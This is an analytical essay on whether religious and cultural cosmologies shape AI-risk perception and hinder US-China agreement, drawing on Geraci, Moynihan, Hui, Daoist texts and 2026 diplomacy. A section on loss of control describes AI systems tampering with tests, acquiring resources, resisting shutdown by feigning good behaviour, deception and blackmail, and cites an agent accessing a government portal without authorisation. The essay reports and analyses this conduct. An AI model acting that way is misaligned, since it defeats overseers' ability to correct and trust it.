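# Non-Western cosmologies of technology and international agreement on AI risk

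## The question and the terms it needs

Governments have begun to negotiate over artificial intelligence, and the harms they are discussing include human extinction. Many writers believe that the fear of an AI catastrophe is a Western story with Christian roots, and that Chinese, Japanese, Indian and other traditions lead people to expect different things from advanced machines and the far future. If these writers are right, countries may struggle to agree on what the risks of AI are, even where their interests would allow agreement.

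Parties can, however, agree on a measure while describing the technology differently. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), called the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese account, reported by the state news agency in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (Xinhua, 2026), called them a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House said both sides had agreed to say "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). But a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, quoted in *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial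 intelligence* (Xinhua, 2026), said only that China respected the American choice. This is a modest example because both names refer to the same thing. Four days after the fact sheet, President Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the new term, and the order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026). The difference came from Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" and had little to do with how the two civilisations think about machines.

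Governments also sometimes use the same term to mean different things. In May 2026 the United States and China endorsed "strategic stability" in Beijing, but they define it differently, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. The White House fact sheet on the summit mentioned rare earths, while China's main diplomatic readout did not. Officials choose such words for bargaining and for audiences at home, so inferring a worldview from them requires further evidence.

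### Terms

A *cosmology of technology* is a tradition's account of what human-made things are, how they fit into the order of the world, and where that world is heading. It can be recent and secular. The American investor Marc Andreessen set one out in a 2023 manifesto, which Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) analysed in *The Stories We Govern By*. Andreessen argues that everything good follows from growth, that technology is the only unlimited source of growth, and that a "techno-capital machine" carries humanity towards abundance. The philosopher Yuk Hui's narrower term, *cosmotechnics*, refers to the union of a cosmic and a moral order through technical activity.

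*Eschatology* is teaching about the end of a person, an age or the world. The Christian doctrine that the dead will rise and face a final judgment is an example that concerns both the person and the world.

*Apocalyptic framing* means presenting AI as leading to one final, near event that ends or transforms the world. The closest example in Oldenburg and Papyshev's material comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects artificial superintelligence to "disempower and wipe out humanity" if people build it without solving the problem of its goals. The framing also includes hopeful forecasts. Some people look forward to the "singularity", the moment when machines overtake human intelligence, as the start of a new age. The term "apocalyptic" describes a forecast's form and leaves open whether the forecast is correct.

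*Existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. A pandemic that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow. The definition doesn't require the catastrophe to have a predicted date or a single decisive moment. Someone who puts the risk from AI at two per cent, spread over two centuries and many small failures, believes in an existential risk without framing it apocalyptically. This distinction is central to much of the argument about whether the worry is "really" religious, because showing that a speaker's imagery is apocalyptic doesn't show that their estimate of the risk is wrong.

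*Loss of control* is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), an article on the news site ChinaTechNews. The agent acted outside human direction, but nothing in the account suggests that people were unable to stop it, so the incident meets only the first part of the definition. Loss of control is also not always an existential threat. A self-copying program that nobody could remove from the internet would be beyond control, but it would not threaten human survival if it did little except waste electricity.

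A *shared risk assessment* is a statement, accepted by parties from different countries, of which AI harms are possible, how likely they are and how grave. In a consensus text, American and Chinese participants in an October 2025 dialogue recognised that AI poses "systemic risks that no single country can address alone" (National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, 2026). This is a start, but it doesn't rank any harms or estimate their likelihood. The September 2026 agreement contains even less, since the two governments promise to exchange views on risks but have not yet said what they think the risks are. Some people in China want the talks to go further. After the summit, the state-run news site China Economic Net published a commentary, *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) (roughly, "Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of AI worldwide"), proposing that the two countries improve their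 systems for assessing safety risks and use joint assessment to reduce misjudgment.

### A chain of three links

The claim that worldviews stand in the way of agreement combines three smaller claims, and each needs the one before it:

1. Traditions differ in how they see machines and the future.
2. These differences shape how people and officials now perceive AI risk.
3. Differences in perception hinder agreement.

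To show that traditions differ, a scholar has to find a way of treating machines or the future that is common in one tradition and rare in others. This requires comparing the whole range of opinion in each tradition. Comparing a Daoist classic with a Californian manifesto proves little, because another scholar could pick a different pair and get the opposite result. The claim that traditions differ would be wrong if they all held roughly the same spread of views, with some people predicting disaster, some enthusiastic and many giving the matter no thought.

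Views within the American debate vary widely. Oldenburg and Papyshev compared MIRI's text and Andreessen's manifesto with a statement of research philosophy from the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which focuses on present harm to marginalised communities. MIRI wants international action to halt AI development or regulate it strictly. Andreessen counts regulation among the enemies of progress. DAIR shares neither MIRI's fear nor Andreessen's enthusiasm, and wants communities to be able to refuse harmful systems even where engineers could build them. Three texts can't show how many Americans hold each view, but they are enough to rule out a single Western one. Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite Bareis and Katzenbach's 2022 comparison of policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, and the differences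 between them were as much political and economic as cultural.

Even if the traditions differ, it remains to be shown that the difference influences anyone who matters to an agreement today. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term *sociotechnical imaginary* for a vision of a desirable future that a society holds collectively and its institutions stabilise. A cosmology in a classical text has to become something like this before it can influence a ministry's decisions. Good evidence of such influence would be a gap in perceived risk between people of different traditions that persists among people of similar income, age, politics and experience of AI. An official citing a doctrine as the reason for a decision would also be some evidence, though officials can cite doctrine afterwards to justify a choice they made on other grounds. The evidence would count against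 the link if the gap disappeared in such comparisons or ran in the opposite direction from the one expected.

In September 2026 the expected pattern was reversed, at least among national leaders. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that the technology must develop under human control. This doesn't show that China is the more fearful country, since both sides dismissed warnings about AI as serving their rival. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, from ChinaTechNews, reports that Trump called the existential warnings a "sick conspiracy" that served China, and that Chinese leaders and Chinese-backed media called similar warnings by the head of the AI company Anthropic a "fearmongering" tactic that served the United States. Rivalry explains these reactions quite well without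 any appeal to beliefs about what machines are.

Chinese specialists who worry about AI risk often argue in security terms. According to a summary in the newsletter aisafetychina, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that non-state groups could gain the means for cyber and biological attacks, and that one country could mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. These arguments don't depend on Chinese philosophy. But international security specialists share a professional vocabulary across borders, so their agreement is poor evidence of what the public or a government's inner circle thinks.

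The claim that differences in perception hinder agreement has to be tested against actual negotiations. The clearest support would be a record of talks that failed, despite compatible interests, because one party did not believe in a harm or thought it trivial. The claim would be refuted if parties with different perceptions regularly reached agreement anyway, and weakened if the failures had other causes. Other causes are easy to find. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) traces the stalling of a 2024 meeting in Geneva to mismatched delegations, and recommends that both countries pair senior officials with technical experts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, gave a different reason for limiting the new dialogue. He wrote, as Stan reported, that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A government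 could share this objection to losing authority even if it accepted every estimate of the danger.

The chain also has stronger and weaker versions. The strong version is that people who do not share a view of the world's end cannot share an assessment of AI risk. A weak version is that worldview is one source of friction among several, which slows talks or affects the wording of a preamble. Evidence against the strong version may not refute the weak one. The third link can also fail while the other two hold, since the philosopher John Rawls and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein both described ways people can agree without sharing an underlying theory.

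### "Western" and "non-Western"

Both labels are rough, but "non-Western" is rougher because it defines people only by what they are not. It covers a Shinto priest, a Nigerian Pentecostal and an Iranian engineer. People within each tradition also disagree, and there is no more reason to expect a single Chinese view of AI than a single American one.

Modern states also draw their outlook from sources other than their classics. China's ruling party professes Marxism, which originated in western Europe and has its own account of where history is heading. Indian courts use many legal ideas inherited from British rule. An official in Beijing or Delhi who writes about AI is probably thinking more about industrial policy and national security than about Confucius or the Upanishads, and may quote a classic only as decoration.

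Religion fits the labels worst. Islam is an Abrahamic religion, like Judaism and Christianity, and has its own detailed teachings about the last day. Christianity is also an African and an Asian religion. Ethiopia's kings adopted it in the fourth century, well before Scandinavia's did, and most Filipinos are Catholic. A simple comparison of "the West" with "the rest" therefore cannot distinguish between the proposed explanations for the fear of AI catastrophe, which make different predictions. If the fear comes from Christian teaching about the end of the world, it ought to be strong in Manila and Addis Ababa. If it comes from Abrahamic teaching in general, it ought to be strong in Cairo and Jakarta as well. If it is a habit of English-speaking technologists, church attendance should make little difference anywhere.

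### What each kind of evidence can show

A historian of ideas can trace where a notion came from and who passed it on, but its origin does not settle whether it is true or whether the people who now hold it care where it came from. Philosophical and religious texts record what a tradition's writers taught, but not how many people believed it. Anthropologists who do fieldwork see what people actually do with machines, though usually in a few places, and the same behaviour may have several explanations. Surveys cover thousands of people across many countries, but they rely on translated questions and short answers, and countries that differ in religion also tend to differ in wealth and in contact with AI. An experimenter can isolate a cause, for instance by reminding half the participants of their religion before asking about robots, but an effect that lasts some minutes in a laboratory is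 weak evidence of what an upbringing does. Government documents show what officials were willing to endorse more reliably than what they believe, since drafters borrow from one another and write with foreign readers in mind. When scientists or clergy from several traditions sign a joint statement, they prove that such people can accept the same sentences, but the organisers will often have invited those who were likely to sign. The record of negotiations bears most directly on agreement itself, but the cases are few, much of the talking happens in private, and worldview, interest and rivalry all influence the outcome together.

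## Intellectual history: is the fear of AI catastrophe a religious inheritance?

For more than two decades, scholars of religion have compared forecasts about intelligent machines with Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. They first studied hopeful books, which predicted that machines would make people immortal, and discussed the prospect of extinction later.

### Apocalyptic AI

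The best-known version of the case comes from the American scholar of religion Robert Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He uses "apocalyptic AI" for popular science that promises eternal life through "uploading", or copying a human mind into a machine. Its main texts are books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, published between 1988 and 2005. Geraci identifies four features that these books share with ancient works such as the Book of Revelation, whose authors expected God to defeat the forces of evil very soon.

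| Feature | Ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses | Moravec, Kurzweil and similar writers |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | Good and evil are in conflict | The mind is valuable and the body holds it back |
| Alienation | Evil powers make good people suffer | People learn slowly, forget quickly and die |
| A coming new world | God sets up a kingdom free of evil | Machines and uploaded minds inhabit a virtual paradise |
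| Transformed bodies | The saved receive glorified, angelic bodies | Minds live on as software, at first in robots and later without bodies |

Both groups also believe the outcome is guaranteed, the ancient writers by God's plan and Moravec and Kurzweil by evolution. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns" holds that orderly systems such as human culture must grow exponentially, which makes the singularity a certainty. Both men expect future minds to resurrect the dead by simulating them, and think the copy would be as good as the original. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest".

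Geraci also looked at how far these ideas had spread. In his survey of robotics enthusiasts, 30 per cent had read at least one of the books, and a 2007 US congressional committee report cited Kurzweil and discussed the singularity. But many people at Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, where Moravec had worked, told Geraci they had never discussed the claims. Most contributors to a 2008 special report in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* thought the singularity was very distant or impossible.

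According to Geraci, the belief in uploading results from "pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". His comparison supports a weaker claim. Two sets of writings can resemble each other because one descends from the other, or because people everywhere dislike pain and death and imagine escaping them. The dislike of death could account for the alienation and the new bodies in both. It explains less well why both predict a single transformation that is near and certain, and descent is a more plausible explanation for that. Geraci also leaves open whether the forecasts are realistic. His main authors are optimists. Moravec, for example, predicted that "antisocial software would sell poorly". The thesis therefore explains why people might place hope in AI, but does little to explain why anyone would expect machines to kill everybody.

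Some writers trace the timetable to Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century Italian monk. He divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit, and taught that the age of the Spirit was close and would bring humanity full spiritual knowledge. The historian David Noble argued that this scheme led later Christians to see technical progress as preparation for the last age, and the writer Erik Davis extended the argument to cyberspace and mind uploading. Kurzweil's six "epochs" of evolution can be matched to Joachim's three ages, with physics and biology in the first, brains and technology in the second, and the merger of humans with machines and the "waking" of the universe in the third. But any six stages can be grouped into three, so the match is poor evidence that Kurzweil's scheme descends from Joachim's. To show that it does, a historian would have to establish who passed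 the idea to whom between medieval Italy and modern California.

Technology executives still write in this hopeful style. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), by the scholar of religion Suzanne van Geuns, finds the expectation of a new age in Andreessen's manifesto and in essays by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. Van Geuns describes calling this a secular religion as "not a gotcha but a guidepost". She thinks the label helps scholars see where people are placing their hopes, but doesn't refute the expectation.

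### From hope to fear

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied hopeful and fearful groups together. She calls their moods existential hope and existential despair, and argues that anxiety underlies both. Her hopeful group was a British conference of transhumanists, people who want to overcome human limits through technology. Speakers there looked forward to redesigning humans so that they would no longer suffer.

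Her example of despair comes from LessWrong, an online forum devoted to rational thinking. In 2010 a member with the username Roko argued that a benevolent superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it, including the dead, whom it could simulate. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of "Roko's Basilisk", saying the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Some members said they had already heard this story in Sunday school. In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84 per cent of respondents held no religious views, but only 30 per cent came from families without any, which suggests that more than half had left a family religion.

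That is decent evidence that a religious pattern can survive the loss of belief. But the Basilisk is a poor guide to the wider worry about AI. It torments people according to what they did for it, as a judge would, whereas the usual fear is of a system that is indifferent to people. The catastrophe that MIRI predicts would kill everyone, including those who warned of it.

In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, Hui (2023) argues that the religious inheritance leads people to misunderstand the machines themselves. Critics still picture a computer as clockwork, a mechanism that follows instructions one at a time and imitates a person badly. Hui calls today's machines "recursive", meaning that they feed results back into their own operation and learn from their errors. People who see them as imitation humans ask only whether the machines will replace them, and the technology industry encourages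 this by announcing the end of one job after another. Optimists and pessimists then both project "an apocalyptic end". Hui wants people to treat machines as prostheses that help them realise their own potential, and would rather suspend the stereotype than the development of AI.

Hui points out that trains, cars and aeroplanes also caused great fear, and few people now worry that these machines will slip out of control. But his own account of recursive machines weakens the comparison. Unlike a train, a recursive machine changes its behaviour in response to results, so it can surprise its makers in ways a train cannot. Hui discusses how people imagine AI and does not examine the engineering case that people could lose control of it.

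### Extinction as a modern idea

Thomas Moynihan, a historian of ideas, argues that human extinction and religious apocalypse are different ideas. An apocalypse gives history meaning, because it reveals a moral order and something of value survives it, whether in an afterlife, in the gods or in a new creation. After an extinction, the physical universe continues with nobody in it to find it good or bad. In *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction*, a timeline based on his book *X-Risk*, Moynihan (2020) says that people could not conceive of human extinction in this sense until a few centuries ago.

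Several beliefs made permanent human extinction hard to conceive. Plato wrote that cataclysms had wiped out humanity before, but he thought it always returned. In the seventeenth century many educated Europeans assumed that other planets had humanlike inhabitants, so any lost world would be replaced. Moynihan told the 80,000 Hours podcast that even early atheists shared this confidence because they accepted the "principle of plenitude", the idea that whatever can happen will happen.

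Science removed these assurances one at a time. In the 1770s the philosopher Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the Earth were destroyed, the human species would disappear with it for good. By 1800 the naturalist Georges Cuvier had identified 23 extinct prehistoric species. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) imagined a plague that killed humanity and left the rest of nature alive. Machines came to be seen as a danger much later. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an AI could improve itself repeatedly and become far more intelligent than humans.

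Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023) dates the decisive change in thinking about human extinction to the 1850s, when physicists formulated the second law of thermodynamics and concluded that the sun would burn out. In its account, Christians had found extinction close to a contradiction in terms because they believed that every person was immortal and that God's plan required humanity. People could take the idea seriously only when these beliefs weakened. Some ancient Greeks had come closer to it, including Xenophanes, who thought in the sixth century BC that floods repeatedly destroyed all human life but was sure that it always came back.

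Moynihan and Salon differ by several decades on when Europeans accepted that extinction could be permanent, but both place it after the rise of modern science. If they are right, the fear that AI will kill everyone can't be a simple copy of Christian teaching, which ruled out such an ending. But both histories cover mainly Western thought, so they don't show that nobody elsewhere had the idea earlier.

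Moynihan has since said that the fear of AI catastrophe, though a new idea, sometimes takes an older, religious form. *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, his essay for *Noema* after the turmoil at OpenAI in late 2023, discusses a dispute between two German philosophers. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was Christian eschatology in disguise, and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that progress was a new idea that people had put to an old use. In his account, Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an answer to the question of where history was heading. When the promised end failed to arrive, they tried to answer the question with the idea of progress, which was not adequate to the task.

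Moynihan suspects that the idea of existential risk is under similar pressure. His main example is the hope that an "aligned" AI, one whose aims match human values, would settle every disagreement and bring history to a perfect end. He also finds a parallel to the fear in medieval theology, where William of Ockham and others distinguished what God actually does from everything God could do, much as researchers now distinguish an aligned superintelligence from an unaligned one. He takes these parallels as a reason to frame the problem carefully, and says that the risks are real.

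### From where a belief came from to whether it is true

*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a six-stage pattern in apocalyptic stories: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of troubles, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Thelot finds all six stages in the AI debate and concludes that warnings of AI catastrophe matter less for policy than as expressions of ancient anxiety.

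Dismissing the fear of AI catastrophe because of any religious origins would be the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging whether a belief is true by its origin. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe had expanded from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists suspected him of bringing the creation story into astronomy. The discovery in the 1960s of radiation left over from the early universe persuaded most of them that he had been broadly right. His religion may have made the idea attractive to him, but the evidence for it did not depend on his religion.

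The six-stage pattern is also too loose to support the conclusion. Thelot's secular example of a rescue is a team of scientists who work out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Asteroids do hit the Earth, and one probably killed the dinosaurs. If the pattern fits real dangers as well as imaginary ones, it can't help a government tell them apart.

Thelot makes a stronger argument by citing a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the world's end, since a poor track record is a reason for doubt. But most of these predictions came from religious traditions, so their failure is weak evidence against forecasts based on a mechanism that engineers can examine. The list would also contain only failures whatever the true level of danger, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction.

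A better argument from religious origins is that they may bias people toward alarm. If people brought up on stories of judgment would raise the alarm nine times out of ten whether or not the danger was real, their alarm would carry no information. A listener should then ignore it and rely on the other evidence, which might still point to danger.

An inherited story can also affect which dangers people notice. Someone who expects a last battle will easily imagine one machine seizing power on one day, but may overlook a slower failure in which people hand over decisions to many systems over decades until they can't take them back. A story with a guaranteed ending may also make people too sure of the outcome and the date. Researchers could test for such a bias by giving the same evidence to people with and without a religious upbringing and comparing their forecasts. Geraci and Thelot compare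 texts, which can't show whether the bias exists or how large it is. People raised on stories of steady progress or foolish prophets could have the opposite bias and find warnings easy to dismiss.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries about AI risk but objects to the religious style in which some people discuss it. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he says that some of the least sensible people in the debate became prominent in 2023 and 2024. He says they thought about AI risk in a "quasi-religious" way and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in resisting calls to stop AI development, but readers can judge his reasons separately from that interest. Most of those reasons concern how AI systems learn.

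### The argument for loss of control

The technical argument has four steps:

1. Developers train an AI system by rewarding the behaviour they want. They do not write its goals into it directly, so it may learn something different from what they intended. If they reward a programming system for passing tests, for example, it may learn to tamper with the tests.
2. As the system becomes more capable, it gets better at pursuing whatever it has learned to pursue. Money, computing power and access to other systems help with almost any task, so it may try to acquire them without being told to.
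3. A system that plans ahead can predict that it will not finish its task if its operators switch it off or retrain it. It therefore has a reason to resist correction, perhaps by behaving well until they are no longer able to stop it.
4. If the system is more capable than the people and tools that supervise it, its resistance succeeds.

None of these steps needs a religious premise. They concern a training method, the usefulness of resources, the consequences of planning and a comparison of abilities. The system need not be conscious or hate anyone, since a "goal" here is only a result its behaviour tends to bring about. Some evidence for the first step already exists. Amodei reports that AI systems have used deception and blackmail, and have cheated by hacking the software environments they work in.

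The steps may still be wrong, but the objections to them are secular too. Amodei thinks that pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. They assume that a system will single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal, whereas real models learn a wide range of humanlike characters from their training text. Later training selects among these characters, and can teach a model how to go about a task as well as what to achieve. Amodei therefore rejects the claim that AI will inevitably seek power. He defends the more modest claim that models behave strangely for many reasons, that some of this behaviour will be persistent and destructive, and that in a very capable system that is hard to control, it could threaten humanity's existence.

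People introduce assumptions that resemble religious ones when they claim more than the four steps support. The argument requires only a system that its operators fail to stop, not an all-powerful one. It gives no date, does not show that the outcome is certain, and concludes only that people would lose control, which need not mean extinction. As a reason to act, it also requires the value judgment that people ought to keep control of their future, but many people outside Christianity would agree with that.

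AI models learn from vast amounts of text, including science fiction in which machines rebel. Amodei suggests that this could lead the models to expect that they will rebel too. If he is right, an inherited story could help cause the danger it describes, and engineers would need to consider where it came from.

### Whether the framing travels

The history of these ideas gives little reason to think that the argument for loss of control belongs to one civilisation. Developers in Hangzhou and San Francisco train their models by much the same methods, and an engineer can follow the argument's four steps without having heard of the Book of Revelation. The imagery of a final day may appeal to fewer people, as may the ambition of filling the cosmos with conscious minds, which Moynihan traces to an old religious belief that the fullest universe is the best one. That ambition affects how grave people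 think an existential catastrophe would be, because some count the loss of those future minds as the largest part of the harm. An official in Delhi or Washington could accept that people might lose control of AI without being moved by that calculation.

These expectations concern readers the historians did not study. Geraci wrote in 2010 that scholars had "no idea" how India's religious traditions might affect robotics there, and called for more fieldwork.

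The apocalyptic form has crossed cultural borders before. Löwith counted Karl Marx among the heirs of biblical eschatology because Marx expected a final struggle followed by a classless society. If Löwith was right, China's ruling party already professes a doctrine descended from the same tradition that supposedly makes AI warnings foreign to it. If he was wrong, and such a resemblance does not prove descent, then the resemblance between AI forecasts and Christian prophecy does not prove that the forecasts descend from Christianity.

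## Philosophical texts: how Chinese thinkers have approached AI

Histories of AI forecasting deal mostly with Western writers. Arguments that China sees AI differently usually draw on the Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist classics, and on living Chinese philosophers who apply them to machines. Yuk Hui has developed a detailed theory of how Chinese thinking about technology differed from European thinking, but it is mainly about the past and is hard to reconcile with attempts to explain present attitudes to AI by quoting ancient texts.

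### Cosmotechnics

Hui's *The Question Concerning Technology In China* (2016) is a reply to a 1953 lecture by the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger argued that modern technology is essentially a way of seeing the world, in which everything becomes stock that people can measure, calculate and exploit. He contrasted it with the ancient Greek *technē*, which he understood as bringing something forth. Some of his East Asian readers used this criticism to affirm "Eastern" values, but Hui thinks they accepted too much of it. Heidegger considered only Greek and modern technology, and he regarded the modern kind as "international", no longer tied to the culture that produced it. That leaves no way to ask what technology meant in China before modernisation.

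Hui describes a conflict between two claims. The first is that technology is the same sort of thing everywhere, because tools extend the body or store memory, and cultures differ only because their circumstances do. The French anthropologist André Leroi-Gourhan, who held a view of this kind, thought that a universal tendency led to the invention of the wheel, while local accidents decided whether a wheel had spokes. The second claim is that people always make things within some account of how the universe is ordered, which affects what they make and what they think they are doing. Hui accepts that people everywhere make tools but denies that they all had the same concept of technology. He hopes that the idea of cosmotechnics will reconcile the two claims.

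Some of Hui's evidence comes from myth. In the Greek story, the Titan Prometheus steals fire for humanity, and Zeus chains him to a cliff. In the Chinese stories, Nüwa makes people from clay, Fuxi invents the eight trigrams (the symbols that form the basis of the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*), and Shennong invents farming and medicine, risking poison by trying hundreds of plants. These three were tribal leaders whom people honoured as gods after their deaths. They give their skills out of kindness, without anyone rebelling against heaven. Hui's main example of a cosmotechnics in practice is Chinese medicine, whose practitioners describe the body in the same terms they use for the universe, such as yin and yang.

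The theory depends on a pair of Chinese terms. *Qi* (器) means a tool or utensil, and is a different word from *qi* (氣), vital energy. *Dao* (道) means the way, both as a path and as the order that runs through all things. A person uses a tool well by using it in accordance with the dao. The Confucian *Book of Rituals* has a long section on ritual vessels because it treats the proper use of such objects as the only way people can maintain morality.

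Hui (2017), in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, illustrates the relation between tools and the dao with a story about a butcher from the *Zhuangzi*, a founding text of Daoism. The butcher, Pao Ding, has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it still cuts as if newly sharpened, because he knows the structure of the ox so well that he moves the blade through the gaps between the joints. Bad butchers cut through bone and need a new knife every month. Pao Ding says he cares about the dao, which is more splendid than skill, and the duke watching him replies that he now knows how to live. For Hui, the story shows that a better knife, or even better technique, would not have made Pao Ding a better butcher.

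Hui argues that modernisation separated qi from dao. After Britain defeated the Qing dynasty in the Opium Wars of the mid-nineteenth century, Chinese reformers decided they needed Western technology and assumed they could import it without changing Chinese thought. But the machines changed how people lived, and the old categories no longer described what people were doing. Hui says that a crude materialism later completed the separation.

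This last step matters most for AI, but people who cite Hui as evidence of a Chinese view of machines tend to overlook it. In the interview *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, Gardels asked him what a Chinese cosmotechnics would look like, since its main products so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and the surveillance state. Hui replied that a better algorithm for China's social credit system would belong to the same single technological culture as everything else. China's modernisers, he said, had "enthusiastically embraced the Western meaning of technology" for 150 years. He hopes that Chinese thinkers will build a new cosmotechnics, but he doesn't claim that Chinese engineers or officials already have one. If his history is right, there is reason to doubt that the ancient relation between qi and dao influences ministries in Beijing today.

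Hui's history may also be too simple. He works largely from texts that a small educated class wrote and read, and he concedes in the interview that contrasting "relational" Chinese thought with Western thought about fixed substances risks oversimplifying. In *Considerazioni sulla concezione cosmotecnica di Hui*, Ratto Vaquer (2022) argues that the connection Hui draws between technology and metaphysics holds for cultures besides China's. Hui would probably partly agree, since he thinks the modern West has a cosmotechnics too, one that sets culture against nature.

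### The well-sweep and the automaton

The *Zhuangzi* also contains a story that is more critical of technology than the butcher's. In the chapter *Heaven and Earth* (James Legge's translation, on the Chinese Text Project), Zigong, a disciple of Confucius, meets an old man watering his vegetables. The man climbs down to a well, fills a jar and carries it back in his arms, with great effort and little result. Zigong recommends a well-sweep, a wooden lever with a heavy back end and a light front end, which could water a hundred plots in a day. The gardener gets angry, then laughs and says he knows about the device but would be ashamed to use it. His teacher taught him that people who have ingenious machines come to have ingenious dealings, and that these produce a certain kind of heart, *ji xin*. Someone with such a heart loses their simplicity, their spirit becomes unsettled, and the dao can't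 remain in them.

Farmers in Egypt used the same lever, and Legge translates its name as "shadoof", the Egyptian word. The well-sweep's design therefore supports the claim that people everywhere arrive at similar tools. The gardener's objection supports Hui's side, because he does not dispute that the lever saves work but judges it by what using it would do to his relation to the dao. Zigong, who had learned from Confucius that a sage looks for large results from little strength, has no answer.

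How much the story is about machines depends on the translation. Legge has the gardener warn of "a scheming mind", which makes cunning the danger, while Kristofer Schipper's version has people with "hearts like machines". *The Notion of the Machine Heart (ji xin 機心) in the Zhuangzi* (Krajewska, 2012) explains that *ji* was the trigger of a crossbow and came to mean whatever sets things in motion, an opportunity, or a machine. *Xin* means both heart and mind. A. C. Graham read the passage as a metaphor about a person's spiritual state, but Krajewska thinks it is also a literal objection to technology.

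On either reading, the harm happens inside the person who uses the tool. The nearest modern equivalent is the worry that people who let an AI system write and decide for them will gradually lose the ability or the wish to do so themselves. But a lever has no aims and can't resist anyone, so the gardener's objection doesn't address a machine that escapes its operators.

Zigong is so shaken by meeting the gardener that he walks thirty *li*, about ten miles, before he recovers, and he tells his disciples that he had been wrong about the way of the sage. Confucius is less impressed when Zigong reports the meeting to him. He says the gardener knows the first thing but not what follows from it, and looks after what is inside him but not what is outside. Readers can therefore find in this passage either a rejection of machines or a criticism of that rejection.

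A story in the *Liezi*, another Daoist text, describes an automaton. The book reached its final form in about the fourth century AD, though parts may be much older. In *Liezi, Book 5*, which Lionel Giles translated in 1912, a craftsman named Yan Shi presents King Mu with a figure that walks, sings in tune and dances in time. Near the end of its performance, it winks at the women of the court. The king is furious and about to execute Yan Shi, who pulls the figure apart to show that it is made of leather, wood, glue and paint, with a complete set of artificial organs. When the king removes the heart, the figure can't speak. Without the liver it can't see, and without the kidneys it can't walk. The king is delighted, asks whether human skill can equal the Creator's, and takes Yan Shi and the figure home.

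The magazine The World of Chinese (2025) retold this story as one of ancient China's robot fantasies. It contrasts well with European tales in which the creature destroys its maker, but the king's fear ends because he can open the machine, see what each part does and stop it by removing one. An official who could inspect and disable an AI system as easily would have little reason to fear losing control of it, whatever philosophy they had grown up with.

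### Three reasons for calm

Bing Song, who directs the Berggruen Institute's China Center, has made the clearest attempt to connect the Chinese classics with current attitudes to AI. She edited *Intelligence and Wisdom*, the institute's collection of essays by 17 thinkers, which was published in Chinese in 2020 after more than two years of meetings between philosophers and AI scientists. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, she says there has been "much less panic" about existential risk in China than in the West, and offers three explanations.

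One theme in Chinese thought is non-anthropocentrism. In the *I Ching*, humanity forms a trinity with heaven and earth and flourishes only by following the laws of nature. Daoists taught that nature and humanity are one, and Buddhists that all sentient beings are equal. Song suggests that people who think this way are used to the idea of sharing the world with beings that are in some ways more capable than humans. Daoist teaching has many immortals, and an AI could be another kind of super-being, or even a companion.

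A few lines earlier, Song draws the opposite lesson from the same belief. She argues that AI is not a natural development, so respect for nature means people should guide it, and it should be "sometimes suppressed". She says many Chinese philosophers advocate this. A belief that supports both welcoming AI and suppressing it can't explain why people feel calm. The reasoning also has a gap, because someone can deny that humans are supreme and still object to their extinction. For example, a Buddhist who counts all sentient beings equally must include eight billion humans.

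Two of Song's other remarks weaken the explanation further. She says that human-centred thinking is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, so non-anthropocentrism may describe the classics better than it describes their modern readers. She also reports that many Chinese philosophers doubt that machines will ever be more intelligent than people. That doubt would explain their calm without reference to Daoism. It is also a prediction about engineering, so it should weaken as machines improve.

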